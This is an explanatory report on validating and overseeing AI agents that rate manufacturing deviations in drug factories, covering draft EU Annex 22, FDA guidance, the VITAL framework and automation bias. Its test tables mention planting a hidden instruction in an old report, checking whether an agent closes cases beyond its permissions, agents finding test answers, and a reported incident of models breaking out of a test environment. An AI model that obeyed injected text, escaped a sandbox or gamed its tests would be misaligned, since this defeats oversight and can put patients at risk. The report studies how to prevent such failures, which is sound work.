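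The inspectors may have agreed on an unpublished text at their last scheduled meeting of the year, on 25 and 26 November, or they may need more time. The same work plan set a target of late 2026 for revising Annex 15, on validation, but GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that the final version is now due in April 2028. Replacing Annex 22's exclusion with a risk-based test would mean rewriting its scope and probably much of the rest.

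Drapeau expects the exclusion to soften but argues that it hardly matters, since a qualified person will have to answer for the decision either way. Responsibility would stay the same, but the exclusion matters more in practice than this argument suggests. If it stays, the tablet factory should not let a language model propose the risk class of a serious deviation, however good its reviewers are. The factory may do so if the exclusion is removed and it has the evidence. Until the Commission decides, a company that builds a critical process around such an agent risks having to remove the agent later.

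In the meantime, Annex 11 and the rest of the guide still apply. According to Potter's summary of the April 2026 panel, Cuddy also said that normal good manufacturing practice still applies to AI.

### The American approach

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions about drugs does not rule out any type of model. According to Drapeau, it requires a company to show that a model is credible for a defined *context of use*, which states what the model is for and which decisions it influences. EY writes that recent FDA guidance also leaves generative AI out of scope, but does not name the document, and the January 2025 draft contains no such exclusion.

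The guidance has seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the context of use, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, records the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

The same model can therefore need very different amounts of evidence depending on its task. Drapeau compares an agent that retrieves and summarises closed deviations for a human investigator with one that determines the probable root cause from the same records. Evidence that the model finds documents well would support the first use but not the second, which requires it to work out why machines and processes fail.

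The guidance covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It probably does not cover an agent that only sorts deviations for a company's own staff. That agent would come under the ordinary manufacturing rules, which do not exclude language models but contain no instructions for testing them.

American companies also face limits. In the Purolea letter, the FDA wanted a person from the quality unit to clear any output from an AI agent used for work under those rules. According to Potter's summary of the April panel, which the agencies did not vet, the FDA's Adam Fisher said the main message of a recent warning letter over AI was the need for human intervention, oversight and ultimate responsibility. Fisher also urged companies reluctant to discuss their AI projects with the FDA to do so.

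The two approaches would differ most over an agent that proposes a critical decision for a person to make. The FDA could accept that arrangement if the evidence and the review were good enough, but the European draft would not allow it if the agent ran on a language model. Many companies would have to follow the stricter rule anyway, because the EU expects manufacturers that export to it to meet its standards. If the tablet factory were in Ohio and sold the same tablets in Cleveland and Berlin, it could hardly use the agent to rate faults only in the tablets meant for Cleveland.

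## How can a system that takes different paths to the same task be validated?

The tablet factory needs evidence that the agent works before using it on regulated records, wherever it sells its tablets. The agent may search the old cases in a different order each time, so the factory can't test it against a single correct path. Instead, the factory can decide what every acceptable run must have in common, run the agent many times on realistic cases, and calculate how often it could still be failing. No US or European regulator has set out how to do this for agents. VITAL, the most detailed method designed for drug development, is new, and nobody has yet shown that it catches failures.

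### What the existing methods cover

Scripted tests still suit the parts of an agent that are ordinary software. A script can show that the agent's account cannot approve a procedure, or that the audit trail records the agent's name. It is much less useful for showing that the agent will find the right six cases among several thousand, because several searches might find them and the next deviation will need a different one.

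For medical device makers, the FDA recommends a more flexible approach, computer software assurance. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance, replaced the September 2025 final version on 3 February 2026. The guidance covers software that companies use to make devices or run their quality systems, and it lists AI tools as an example. It does not cover drug manufacture, but a drug company could borrow the reasoning.

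Under this guidance, the amount of testing depends on what happens if a function fails. A function has *high process risk* if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The FDA gives the example of software that orders and delivers materials to a production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the software also does the checking.

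The risk would vary between the tablet-factory agent's steps. The FDA lists routing CAPAs among functions that are generally not high risk, so opening a task to inspect a feeder would probably need only light testing. Rating the deviation could be high risk if nobody reviewed the rating, because the agent would be judging a product or process with little human awareness.

For lower-risk functions, the FDA suggests unscripted testing, in which testers explore the software, guess where it might fail and try to break it. For higher-risk functions, it suggests detailed scripts, alone or combined with unscripted tests. Its worked examples include repeating tests in various scenarios.

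Unscripted testing suits agents well, but the guidance doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test or how to treat one that passes once and later fails with the same input. In the FDA's sample test record, a tester types text into a spreadsheet field meant for numbers, sees an error, adds a rule to the field and passes the retest. That result is convincing for a spreadsheet, but an agent may pass a retest by chance.

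The engineering society ISPE publishes GAMP, a series of guides to validating computer systems, and added one on AI in 2025. In *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025) describe the guide they produced with colleagues, including its advice on how to choose suitable data, test a model's robustness, and monitor it with live data. Stockton and Heitmann told Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment* that the guide also covers large language models, with a case study of one that summarises safety information about medicines. This advice would help to test the model inside an agent, but the guide's leaders don't mention agents, or how to test their use of tools, in either account.

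The seven-step credibility framework in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) was still a draft in July 2026. Bilodeau reported that month that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026). No final version seems to have appeared since.

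The framework helps a company decide how much evidence a model needs for a particular use, but it deals with the model and its output, and an agent can produce a good output through unacceptable steps. The draft exempts internal workflows only if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, and a footnote counts companies' own actions under the manufacturing rules as regulatory decision-making. The draft may therefore apply to an agent that rates deviations in a factory, even if only the factory's staff see the ratings.

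### Setting limits for every path

Burugupalli and colleagues compared seven groups of rules and standards, including the FDA's software assurance guidance and draft Annex 22. They found that these covered intended use, data and change control well, but had much less on limiting what an agent can do or reconstructing what it did between the question and the answer. They propose judging the agent's whole path as well as its output. Under this approach, runs can differ in wording and steps as long as they stay within their limits and give stable results where the results matter.

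Suppose the tablet factory runs its agent 20 times on the report of overweight tablets. Its testers could require that in every run the agent

- opens the fault history of the press in question;
- cites only cases that exist and that it has read;
- writes nothing outside the fields it has permission to change;
- passes the case to a person if the press's history is missing;
- proposes the same risk class, and the right one.

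The agent would be free to vary the order of its searches, its wording and its choice among equally relevant cases. A run would fail if the agent proposed the right class without opening the press's history, because next time the history might contain the two earlier weight faults that change the answer.

Software can check most of these requirements from the agent's log, but an expert has to decide whether the retrieved cases were relevant and whether the class was right, and experts may disagree. Testers will fail good runs if they insist on the same six cases every time, and pass bad ones if they accept any six.

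### How VITAL works

VITAL stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. Burugupalli and colleagues based it on 113 publications, their comparison of standards, and their 18 interviews with specialists.

Few of the 113 publications covered some of the problems most specific to agents. While 98 dealt with models that drift or keep learning, only 14 dealt with security and the misuse of tools, and only five with limits on autonomy and points where a person must give approval. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each. VITAL is therefore based mostly on informed opinion, with little data on how agents fail in drug companies.

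The method has four layers. A company describes the use and its risk, puts controls in place, tests the agent's behaviour, and documents the results. The risk score starts from the ten-level ladder of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information |
| 2 | Summarises it without judging it |
| 3 | Points out patterns without ranking them |
| 4 | Applies fixed scoring rules |
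| 5 | Recommends, and a person decides |
| 6 | Recommends after weighing several changing signals |
| 7 | Carries out pre-approved actions, such as creating tasks |
| 8 | Plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal |
| 9 | Balances competing goals, such as cost, speed and risk |
| 10 | Changes its own decision rules over time |

The level depends on both what the agent is supposed to do and what it could plausibly do if a control failed or somebody compromised the agent. If the tablet-factory agent only recommends a risk class, but its account could also close cases, the factory should score it as an agent that can close cases. Human review does not lower the level. Burugupalli and colleagues treat that review as a control, which the company must test like any other.

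The company then multiplies the level, *A*, by three factors to get the overall risk, *R*:

*R* = *A* × *M*<sub>reversibility</sub> × *M*<sub>transparency</sub> × *M*<sub>patient</sub>

The reversibility factor is 1.0 if people can easily undo the agent's work, 1.25 if they can partly undo it, and 1.5 if it is difficult to undo. The transparency factor uses the same three values and rises as the agent's work becomes harder to explain or challenge. The patient factor is 1.0 if the agent has no plausible effect on patients, 1.25 if the effect is indirect, 1.5 if the agent affects who is eligible for a trial, and 3.0 for direct care or a safety-critical action.

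A score below 5 is low risk, from 5 to just under 10 moderate, from 10 to just under 20 high, from 20 to just under 35 very high, and above 35 critical. Some uses also have a minimum category. A patient factor of 1.5 makes the use at least high risk, and a factor of 3.0 makes it at least very high. A factor of 3.0 combined with level 7 or above makes it critical. Without these minimums, an agent that only looked up drug doses for nurses could score 3 (1 × 1 × 1 × 3) and be rated low risk.

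One of the team's worked cases is a real AstraZeneca system that analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. The agent breaks a research question into steps, defines a group of patients, queries databases, runs statistical tools and writes a report. It plans its own steps, so it is at level 8. Staff can reject and rerun an analysis, and a reproducible notebook records how the agent carried it out, so the first two factors are 1.0. The patient factor is 1.25 because the results may indirectly influence which trials the company runs. The score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just enough for high risk.

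Level 7 is a reasonable starting point for the tablet-factory agent because it opens CAPA tasks. The reversibility factor is 1.25 because somebody can reopen a case wrongly rated "minor", but perhaps not before the tablets have left the factory. The transparency factor is 1.0 if the log records every search and action. The patient factor is 1.25 because the agent affects patients only indirectly. The score is then 7 × 1.25 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 10.9, or high risk.

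Small changes in the design would change the agent's category. If the agent could only recommend, and its account permissions allowed nothing more, it would drop to level 5 and score 7.8, which is moderate. If the factory decided that rating a weight fault was a safety-critical action, the patient factor would be 3.0 and the agent would be critical regardless of its score.

### Controls, tests and evidence

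Before testing starts, VITAL requires controls in eight areas: the quality system and its responsibilities, the data, the agent's design, the approach to testing, the traceability of the agent's behaviour, monitoring and change control, outside suppliers, and transparency to auditors. The design controls are the most specific to agents. They include giving the agent only the permissions it needs, blocking certain actions, and setting rules for when it must stop or call a person.

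The tests fall into five areas. Burugupalli and colleagues describe each in general terms, and the tablet factory could turn them into tests like these:

| Area | Possible test at the tablet factory |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | Submit a vague deviation report and see whether the agent looks for the missing facts before rating it |
| Use of tools | Set a task that the agent could finish sooner by closing the case itself, and check that it does not try |
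| Retrieval | Hide an instruction in an old report to rate every fault "minor", and see whether the agent obeys it |
| Coordination and hand-offs | Remove the tablet weights from the summary that one component passes to the next, and see whether the second notices |
| Interaction with people | Give reviewers a run with a missing case, and see whether they can spot the gap and stop the agent |

The results go into a file with ten categories of evidence: specifications for the system's context of use, data, design, logging and transparency; a description of who is responsible for what; a test protocol; the test results; a monitoring plan; and a register of outside suppliers and models. The amount of detail depends on the risk category.

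Because a weak decision can be hard to spot in a large file, Burugupalli and colleagues add a short record of the decision itself. It lists the claims that must be true for the approval to stand, the evidence used to settle each one, and any failed tests or disagreements. At the tablet factory, one claim might be that the agent always opens the history of the right press. If the log later showed that the agent had failed to do so, the factory would know to reopen the approval.

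VITAL also sensibly allows a company to use a supplier's test results if the supplier tested a similar task with the same model, tools and permissions, and nothing important has changed since. A high score on a public benchmark will rarely meet those conditions.

### What the score is worth

VITAL multiplies ranks as if they were measurements. The ladder puts agents in order of autonomy, but nothing shows that level 8 is twice as risky as level 4. The formula also seems to get the increases in risk the wrong way round, because allowing a search tool to write summaries (level 1 to level 2) doubles the risk, while allowing an agent to rewrite its own decision rules (level 9 to level 10) adds only 11%.

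The formula also cannot produce a critical score without the patient factor of 3.0, because the highest possible score is then 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75. An opaque agent that rewrites its own rules and takes actions that are hard to undo would not be critical unless somebody judged that it affected direct care or took safety-critical actions. In a factory, that judgement matters more than the arithmetic, and the factor of 1.5 for deciding trial eligibility doesn't apply. Burugupalli and colleagues allow companies outside clinical work to define their own scale of consequences, and a factory would have to do so.

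The team calls its values illustrative and tested two alternatives, one that spread the factors slightly further apart and one that brought them closer together. The last row shows the same alternatives applied to the tablet-factory agent.

| Use | Original values | Wider spread | Narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and treatment analysis | 10.0, high | 10.8, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, moderate | 7.4, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
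| Rescuing slow trial enrolment | 11.7, high | 14.8, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, very high | 33.5, very high | 17.6, high |
| Tablet-factory agent | 10.9, high | 12.8, high | 8.5, moderate |

With the narrower spread, three of the team's four cases drop a category, and so does the tablet-factory agent. Since companies may choose their own values, one that wants to avoid a "high" rating can find a defensible set that gives "moderate". A company should therefore fix its values before it scores anything, and apply them to all its agents.

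More seriously, the four applications, two to real systems and two to illustrative ones, show only how to classify a system and plan its tests. Burugupalli and colleagues describe errors that a plausible answer could hide, such as blaming a hospital for slow enrolment when the trial's entry criteria are the cause, but they report no failure rates and don't compare VITAL with another method. They acknowledge that they haven't yet established how well it performs.

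A planned study would test VITAL on three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA over 12 to 18 months. It may measure whether independent validators assign the same risk category, how long validation takes, and what share of known failure modes the tests catch. The last measure matters most. It would be even better if a company that had no part in creating VITAL ran the same study.

For now, the score is useful mainly for ranking a company's own agents and getting people to discuss what each one could do if something went wrong. VITAL's tests of the agent's behaviour are its stronger part, but the framework does not set a minimum number of runs or an acceptable failure rate.

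### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to handle a deviation and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, only about 82% of runs will succeed (0.99^20). For 99% of runs to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

The errors probably aren't independent. If they all occurred in the same difficult 1% of cases, 99% of runs would succeed, but if no two occurred in the same run, 80% would. An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. Testing the steps separately therefore leaves a wide range of possible success rates, so the factory has to test complete runs.

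Now suppose the factory tests 300 complete runs, chosen to represent real work, and sees no failures. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 by luck (0.99³⁰⁰). The factory can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* runs without a failure is 3/*n*, so showing that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

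A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the factory would need about 470 runs with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1%. A tester who reruns the failed case and records only the pass discards the most informative result of the test. Under draft Annex 22, as published by PIC/S, a company must document and investigate any failure to meet its criteria and justify leaving out any test data.

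It also matters whether the 300 runs use 300 different cases. If the factory runs 30 cases ten times each and the agent never fails, the factory learns a lot about those 30 cases but can conclude only that the agent fails on no more than about 10% of cases in general. Repeating cases is still useful, because an agent that gets a case right nine times in ten will usually pass a single test of it but will pass five in a row only 59% of the time.

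Serious cases are usually rare. If only 15 of the 300 cases are major deviations and the agent gets all of them right, it could still be missing up to 18% of major deviations. This is why the draft requires each subgroup of the test data, as well as the whole, to be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence. It mentions site as one possible way to divide the data. Dividing the results by site could have exposed the tool that underrated deviations from a packaging plant before anyone relied on it.

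A factory with 150 deviations a year would need 20 years to collect 3,000 real cases for testing. It could generate cases with a language model, but the draft recommends against this and requires a full justification from companies that do it. Generated cases are likely to follow the patterns the model has learned, and may leave out the kinds of real cases the agent handles badly. A small factory may therefore be unable to show that serious errors are rare enough, and would do better to limit the agent to steps where an error does little harm.

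### Testing on cases the agent has not seen

A test shows little about an agent if its model was trained on the test data. Draft Annex 22 requires companies to keep test data out of a model's training, and normally to keep people who have seen that data from taking part in the training. Companies may apply the same principles to language models in non-critical work.

A company that rents a language model cannot inspect the supplier's training data, so it cannot check whether that data includes its test cases. The factory's internal deviation reports are less likely to be included than published warning letters or textbook examples, but an employee may have pasted a few into a chatbot whose supplier trains on users' conversations. The safest test cases are deviations that happened after the supplier finished training the model. The draft lists collecting test data after training as one way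 to keep the test data independent.

An agent can also look up the answer to a test. If the factory tests it on a deviation from last March, the database it searches may contain the final report on that deviation, including the risk class. The testers need to hide that report and everything else written after the date of the deviation. Otherwise the agent may pass by finding the existing rating, which wouldn't show that it can rate a new deviation.

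A third leak comes from the developers. If they change the agent's instructions each time it fails a test and then retest it on the same cases, they gradually fit the instructions to the test. The effect is similar to retraining the model on those cases. The draft requires companies to record how many times they have used their test data, which would at least make this reuse visible. The factory should keep one set of cases for development and another for the final test only.

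The recorded answers may be wrong as well. If a hurried investigator rated a serious fault as "minor", an agent that rates it correctly will fail the test. The draft requires a very high degree of correctness in these answers and suggests that several experts verify them independently.

### Confidence scores

When a company tests a model that classifies data, draft Annex 22 requires the system, where applicable, to record how confident the model is in each answer. The company should also consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. In the tablet factory, the system would then send doubtful cases to an investigator without a proposed rating.

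This works only if the confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning that answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. The factory can check this against its test cases. If the agent was right in only 75 of the 100 cases it scored at around 90%, the factory must either correct the scores or ignore them.

A language model's word probabilities are a doubtful source of confidence scores. If the agent's search missed the two earlier weight faults, "minor" may be a very likely next word after the six reassuring cases it found. The score would then be high even though the search had failed. Asking the agent to state its confidence in words does not solve this, because it still does not know about the missing cases.

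Comparing the answers from several runs would not reveal an error that the agent makes every time. Checking the agent's steps, such as whether it opened the press's history, is more likely to catch a failed search than scoring the final answer.

### Measuring the people first

Under draft Annex 22, an expert in the process must define the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company must know how well its people do the job now.

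Many factories probably don't know how often their investigators misjudge a deviation. The tablet factory could find out by taking 200 closed cases, removing the original ratings and having a panel of experts rate them again. If the panel agreed with the original rating in 184 cases (92%), the investigators' true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 87% to 95%. An agent that agreed with the panel in 93% of the same cases would have shown that it was in the same range as the investigators, but not that it was better.

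Accuracy also doesn't measure how harmful the errors are. If most of the investigators' 16 errors were minor faults rated too high, those errors wasted some of the factory's time. An agent that made 14 errors would score higher, but it would be far more dangerous if all 14 were major faults rated "minor". The criteria should set a separate limit for missed major faults.

The fairest test compares investigators working alone with investigators working with the agent, since a person will still make the final decision. Testing the agent alone cannot show whether it helps them. An agent less accurate than the investigators could still help by finding old cases they would have missed, while a more accurate one could make their work worse if they stop looking for themselves.

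### When an agent writes its own test evidence

Validation produces a lot of paperwork, and an agent could write the test cases, run them, judge the results and draft the report. The FDA's software assurance guidance allows automated testing and prefers digital records, such as system logs, to screenshots. However, it counts software that automatically tests production software as part of the quality system, so a device maker must validate the testing software too.

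The FDA considers such supporting software lower risk in many cases. Its example is a tool that records a user's clicks and turns them into test scripts. If the tool fails, it causes a delay, because it runs in a separate test environment. An agent that judges test results can do more harm by passing a system that should have failed, so a company should not rate it lower risk merely because it is a testing tool.

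Suppose a second agent grades the 300 runs and finds no failures, but the grader misses half of all real failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 2% instead of 1%. If both agents run on the same language model, the grader may miss far more than half, because it is likely to accept the first agent's wrong answers as correct.

Burugupalli and colleagues accept automated graders as a way to run more tests, but they want companies to check the graders against independent evidence and to keep expert judgement wherever the results influence decisions about clinical development. The factory could check its grader by planting known errors, such as a missing case or an invented citation, in 50 recorded runs and counting how many the grader finds. People should choose the errors, since an agent may choose errors it can recognise.

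Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that a company should also validate the environment in which it tests an agent, including the network connections and passwords the agent could reach. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test through a previously unknown software flaw and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the tablet factory, an agent under test should have a copy of the deviation database and no route to the real one.

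Finally, a person has to approve the evidence. The FDA recommends that the record include who did the testing and when, what went wrong, and why the software is acceptable anyway. An agent can draft all of this in minutes, and the draft will probably look complete. Purolea's owner had agent-written documents that nobody had properly checked. A reviewer at the tablet factory could start by opening the logs of ten runs marked as passes in the report and deciding independently whether the agent should have passed.

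## What must human oversight consist of, and how well does it work?

Human oversight prevents harm only if the reviewer can see what went wrong and has the power and time to stop it. Drug regulators already require a person to check automated work, but they leave most of the details to the company. Experiments in medicine suggest that even experts often accept a computer's wrong answer. A company therefore needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and most companies have little practice at this.

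### One person in place of two

Since 2008, section 211.68(c) of the US FDA's rules has let a machine take the place of one of two people for some tasks, as long as a person checks the result. Some commenters argued that a validated system with real-time alarms needed no human check, but the FDA's *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008) repeated the agency's 1995 view that no automated system can "completely substitute for human oversight and supervision". Another commenter proposed that validation itself should count as the check. The FDA replied that confirming a system's validated status cannot replace checking how it actually performs.

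The agency also refused to let equipment both perform a step and check it. It even rejected a proposal to let a bar-code scanner verify that a worker had picked the right ingredient, though it accepted that such a system might be possible.

The human check can be limited, however. The FDA does not normally expect anyone to repeat a machine's calculations by hand, or to watch every ingredient enter a continuous process. The eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* requires only that one person "checks that the equipment properly performed the operation". The company decides how often to check, based on the system and its controls. The checker need not be the machine's operator but must be trained for the task.

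The FDA's policy guide *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982) accepts that a computer may perform, supervise or check significant production steps. The company must validate the program and record specific checks at the first step, the last step and any branch in between. It must also show that the computer examines the same conditions as a person would, at least as accurately. When a commenter cited the guide in 2008 as permission to drop the human check, the FDA answered that the guide only explained how to fill in the batch record.

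Section 211.68(c) does not cover the rating of deviations, so it does not apply to the tablet-factory agent. The FDA's reasoning still suggests that a second agent reviewing the first could be a useful extra control, but that an inspector would probably still expect a person to confirm that the pair works. Agents also differ greatly from the machines the FDA had in mind in the 1982 guide. A tablet press has a few branches in its program, whereas an agent chooses its next action at almost every step.

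### Less testing in exchange for closer review

Draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision. In that case, clause 3.3 requires the company to include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. The company must also monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of the reviews. The company may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model.

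Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, and Drapeau both read the two clauses as a trade-off in which a company that can establish less about the model must establish more about the reviewer. Bhandari thinks the human side is harder, because most teams know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

Human review can justify less testing only if the reviewer can recognise the errors that testing would have found. In the tablet factory, a test could show that the agent sometimes fails to open the press's fault history. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary cannot make up for skipping that test. Companies will also be most tempted to test less where testing is difficult, and errors in those tasks may be the hardest for a reviewer to spot.

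This trade-off applies to the models that the draft allows in critical work. For language models, PIC/S's text makes qualified people responsible for the outputs, no matter how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets more detailed oversight duties, but it probably does not apply to the tablet-factory agent. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

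These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. This exemption does not cover systems meant for use by public authorities.

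According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a system is high-risk if it is a product of a type listed in Annex I that needs outside assessment, is a safety component of such a product, or has a use listed in Annex III. Annex I does not include medicines, and Annex III does not include rating deviations. The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems meant only for automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety.

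"Critical" in draft Annex 22 and "high-risk" in the AI Act are different categories, as the software supplier Scilife points out. An agent that rates a serious deviation could be critical under draft Annex 22 but not high-risk under the AI Act.

Agents used in drug development may also be exempt. The drug makers' federation EFPIA argues that the Act does not apply to AI tools used solely for medicines research and development, and that most of them would not be high-risk anyway. EFPIA has an interest in this reading. The exemption covers systems developed specifically for scientific research, so a general-purpose agent that a company bought for its whole business and then used in a trial might not qualify. The argument that most of these tools would not be high-risk is stronger because it depends on what the annexes list.

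However, an agent that is part of a medical device may be high-risk. Software that assigns work to employees based on their behaviour, or that monitors and evaluates their performance, may also be high-risk, because Annex III lists both uses. If the tablet factory bought an AI tool to score its deviation reviewers, that tool could come under Article 14 even though the agent they review does not.

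The factory already has a milder duty under Article 4, as amended in 2026. Like any organisation that uses AI, it must take measures to help its staff understand the technology.

### Where to put the person

With few detailed rules to follow, the factory has to design its own oversight. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), in *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, describe five stages of autonomy from ISPE's guide to AI:

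1. The software runs alongside the process, and nobody uses its output to make decisions.
2. A person decides on every output.
3. The software decides, and users can control and correct it.
4. The software calls a person only when its input or output is outside a set range.
5. The software controls and corrects itself.

They place the extraction of facts from side-effect reports at stage 2, though recurring kinds of case could move to stage 3 or 4 once the software has proved reliable. Camera inspection of injectable drugs is at stage 4.

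Stage 4 suits a camera better than an agent, because an engineer can define an acceptable range for the brightness of an image, but it is difficult to define one for the relevance of six old cases. If an agent calls for help only when it detects its own mistakes, it will not alert anyone to the ones it misses.

An agent carries out a series of actions, so the factory also has to decide when a person steps in. That depends mainly on whether anyone can undo an action before it does harm.

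| Design | When it suits | Possible use in the tablet factory |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action first | The action is hard to undo, or could affect patients before anyone notices | Entering the risk class; closing a case; changing a procedure |
| A person approves the plan | The steps are predictable and none does much harm alone | Searching past cases and drafting the report |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | Errors are cheap and easy to correct | The wording and filing of routine tasks |
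| A person watches and can stop the agent | The agent acts often, and people can reverse its actions | Opening CAPA tasks to inspect equipment |

The risk class belongs in the first row even if the software has an undo button, because the tablets may be sold before anyone presses it.

A reviewer who approves an agent's whole plan is interrupted far less often than one who approves each action. The agent might, for example, propose to read a press's fault history, retrieve similar cases from the past five years and draft a report. But the reviewer approves this plan before the agent has found anything, so the approval cannot cover the report's conclusions. The agent may also change course after reading the results, so software outside the agent should block any action that was not in the plan until somebody approves a new one.

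Sampling is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 200 wrong, a random sample of 500 actions will contain about ten of the errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but the other 190 or so remain in the records.

The power to stop an agent is less useful if the agent acts quickly. If an agent takes ten actions a minute and its supervisor needs three minutes to notice a problem, it will take another 30 actions before the supervisor notices. The supervisor can cancel 30 requests to inspect feeders, but 30 wrongly closed cases would be more serious. The factory could slow the agent down or hold each action for an hour before it takes effect.

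Under the broad reading of the FDA's letter to Purolea, a person would have to approve every output before it is used, so companies in the United States could rarely rely on sampling or supervision instead.

### Information, authority and time

In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must be allowed and able in practice to act on that view in the time available. The committee was discussing automated decisions in general, but these conditions also make sense in a factory.

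If the agent's search misses the two earlier weight faults, even a careful, senior and well-trained reviewer could approve the "minor" rating. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the press's fault history directly from the maintenance database, along with the technician's original report.

A reviewer who rates the deviation before seeing the agent's rating can't be swayed by it. Reviewing in this order loses much of the time the agent was meant to save, so the factory might require it only for every potentially serious deviation and a random share of the rest.

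A reviewer who disagrees with the agent must be able to hold the batch or switch off the agent without permission from the production manager, who may have a delivery deadline to meet. Reviewers also need enough time. If reading the original report and the history takes 20 minutes and the schedule allows five, they will review only what the agent wrote.

AI-written prose is likely to be good. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, Brice Dreamer, a consultant at Eliquent Life Sciences, says that ordinary software often fails visibly, with an alarm or an empty field, whereas an AI-written document can look complete and be wrong where it matters most. Dreamer advises reviewers to check whether each reference exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the requirement applies to the product.

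Oversight may also fade once a system is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Doctors took part in development and testing in nearly all the projects, but none of the studies reported a formal way for doctors to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some hospitals may have had one that went unreported, so the evidence is weaker than the title suggests.

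### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled the results of several experiments with software that advises doctors in their review of the subject, *Automation bias* (2012). Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) later reported a much larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with what they believed was help from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

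Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate and no patient's care depended on the answers. Deviation reviewers also read documents rather than images, and no drug maker appears to have published a similar experiment with them.

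People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a reliable agent is likewise looking for rare errors.

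Some of the only large-scale data on how people respond to agents' requests comes from software developers. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company found that newer users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

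These users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, which may be sensible for someone who can restore yesterday's code in seconds. The 93% approval rate does not show that they were careless. The same rate would result if 7% of the agent's requests were bad and users caught them all, or if 20% were bad and users missed most of them.

Stockton and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in drug safety work. If reviewers rarely change the software's output, they may have stopped noticing its mistakes, or the software may be good. Dreamer rightly treats a correction rate that falls to zero, or a sudden drop in review time, as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. Stockton and colleagues also accept that such a signal could lead a company to give the software more autonomy. A company would be unwise to do so before an independent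 check shows which explanation is true.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent gets 200 of 10,000 actions wrong and reviewers check every action. If they catch 70% of the errors, 60 remain, and if they catch 30%, 140 remain, even though the agent, the procedure and the signatures could be identical in both cases.

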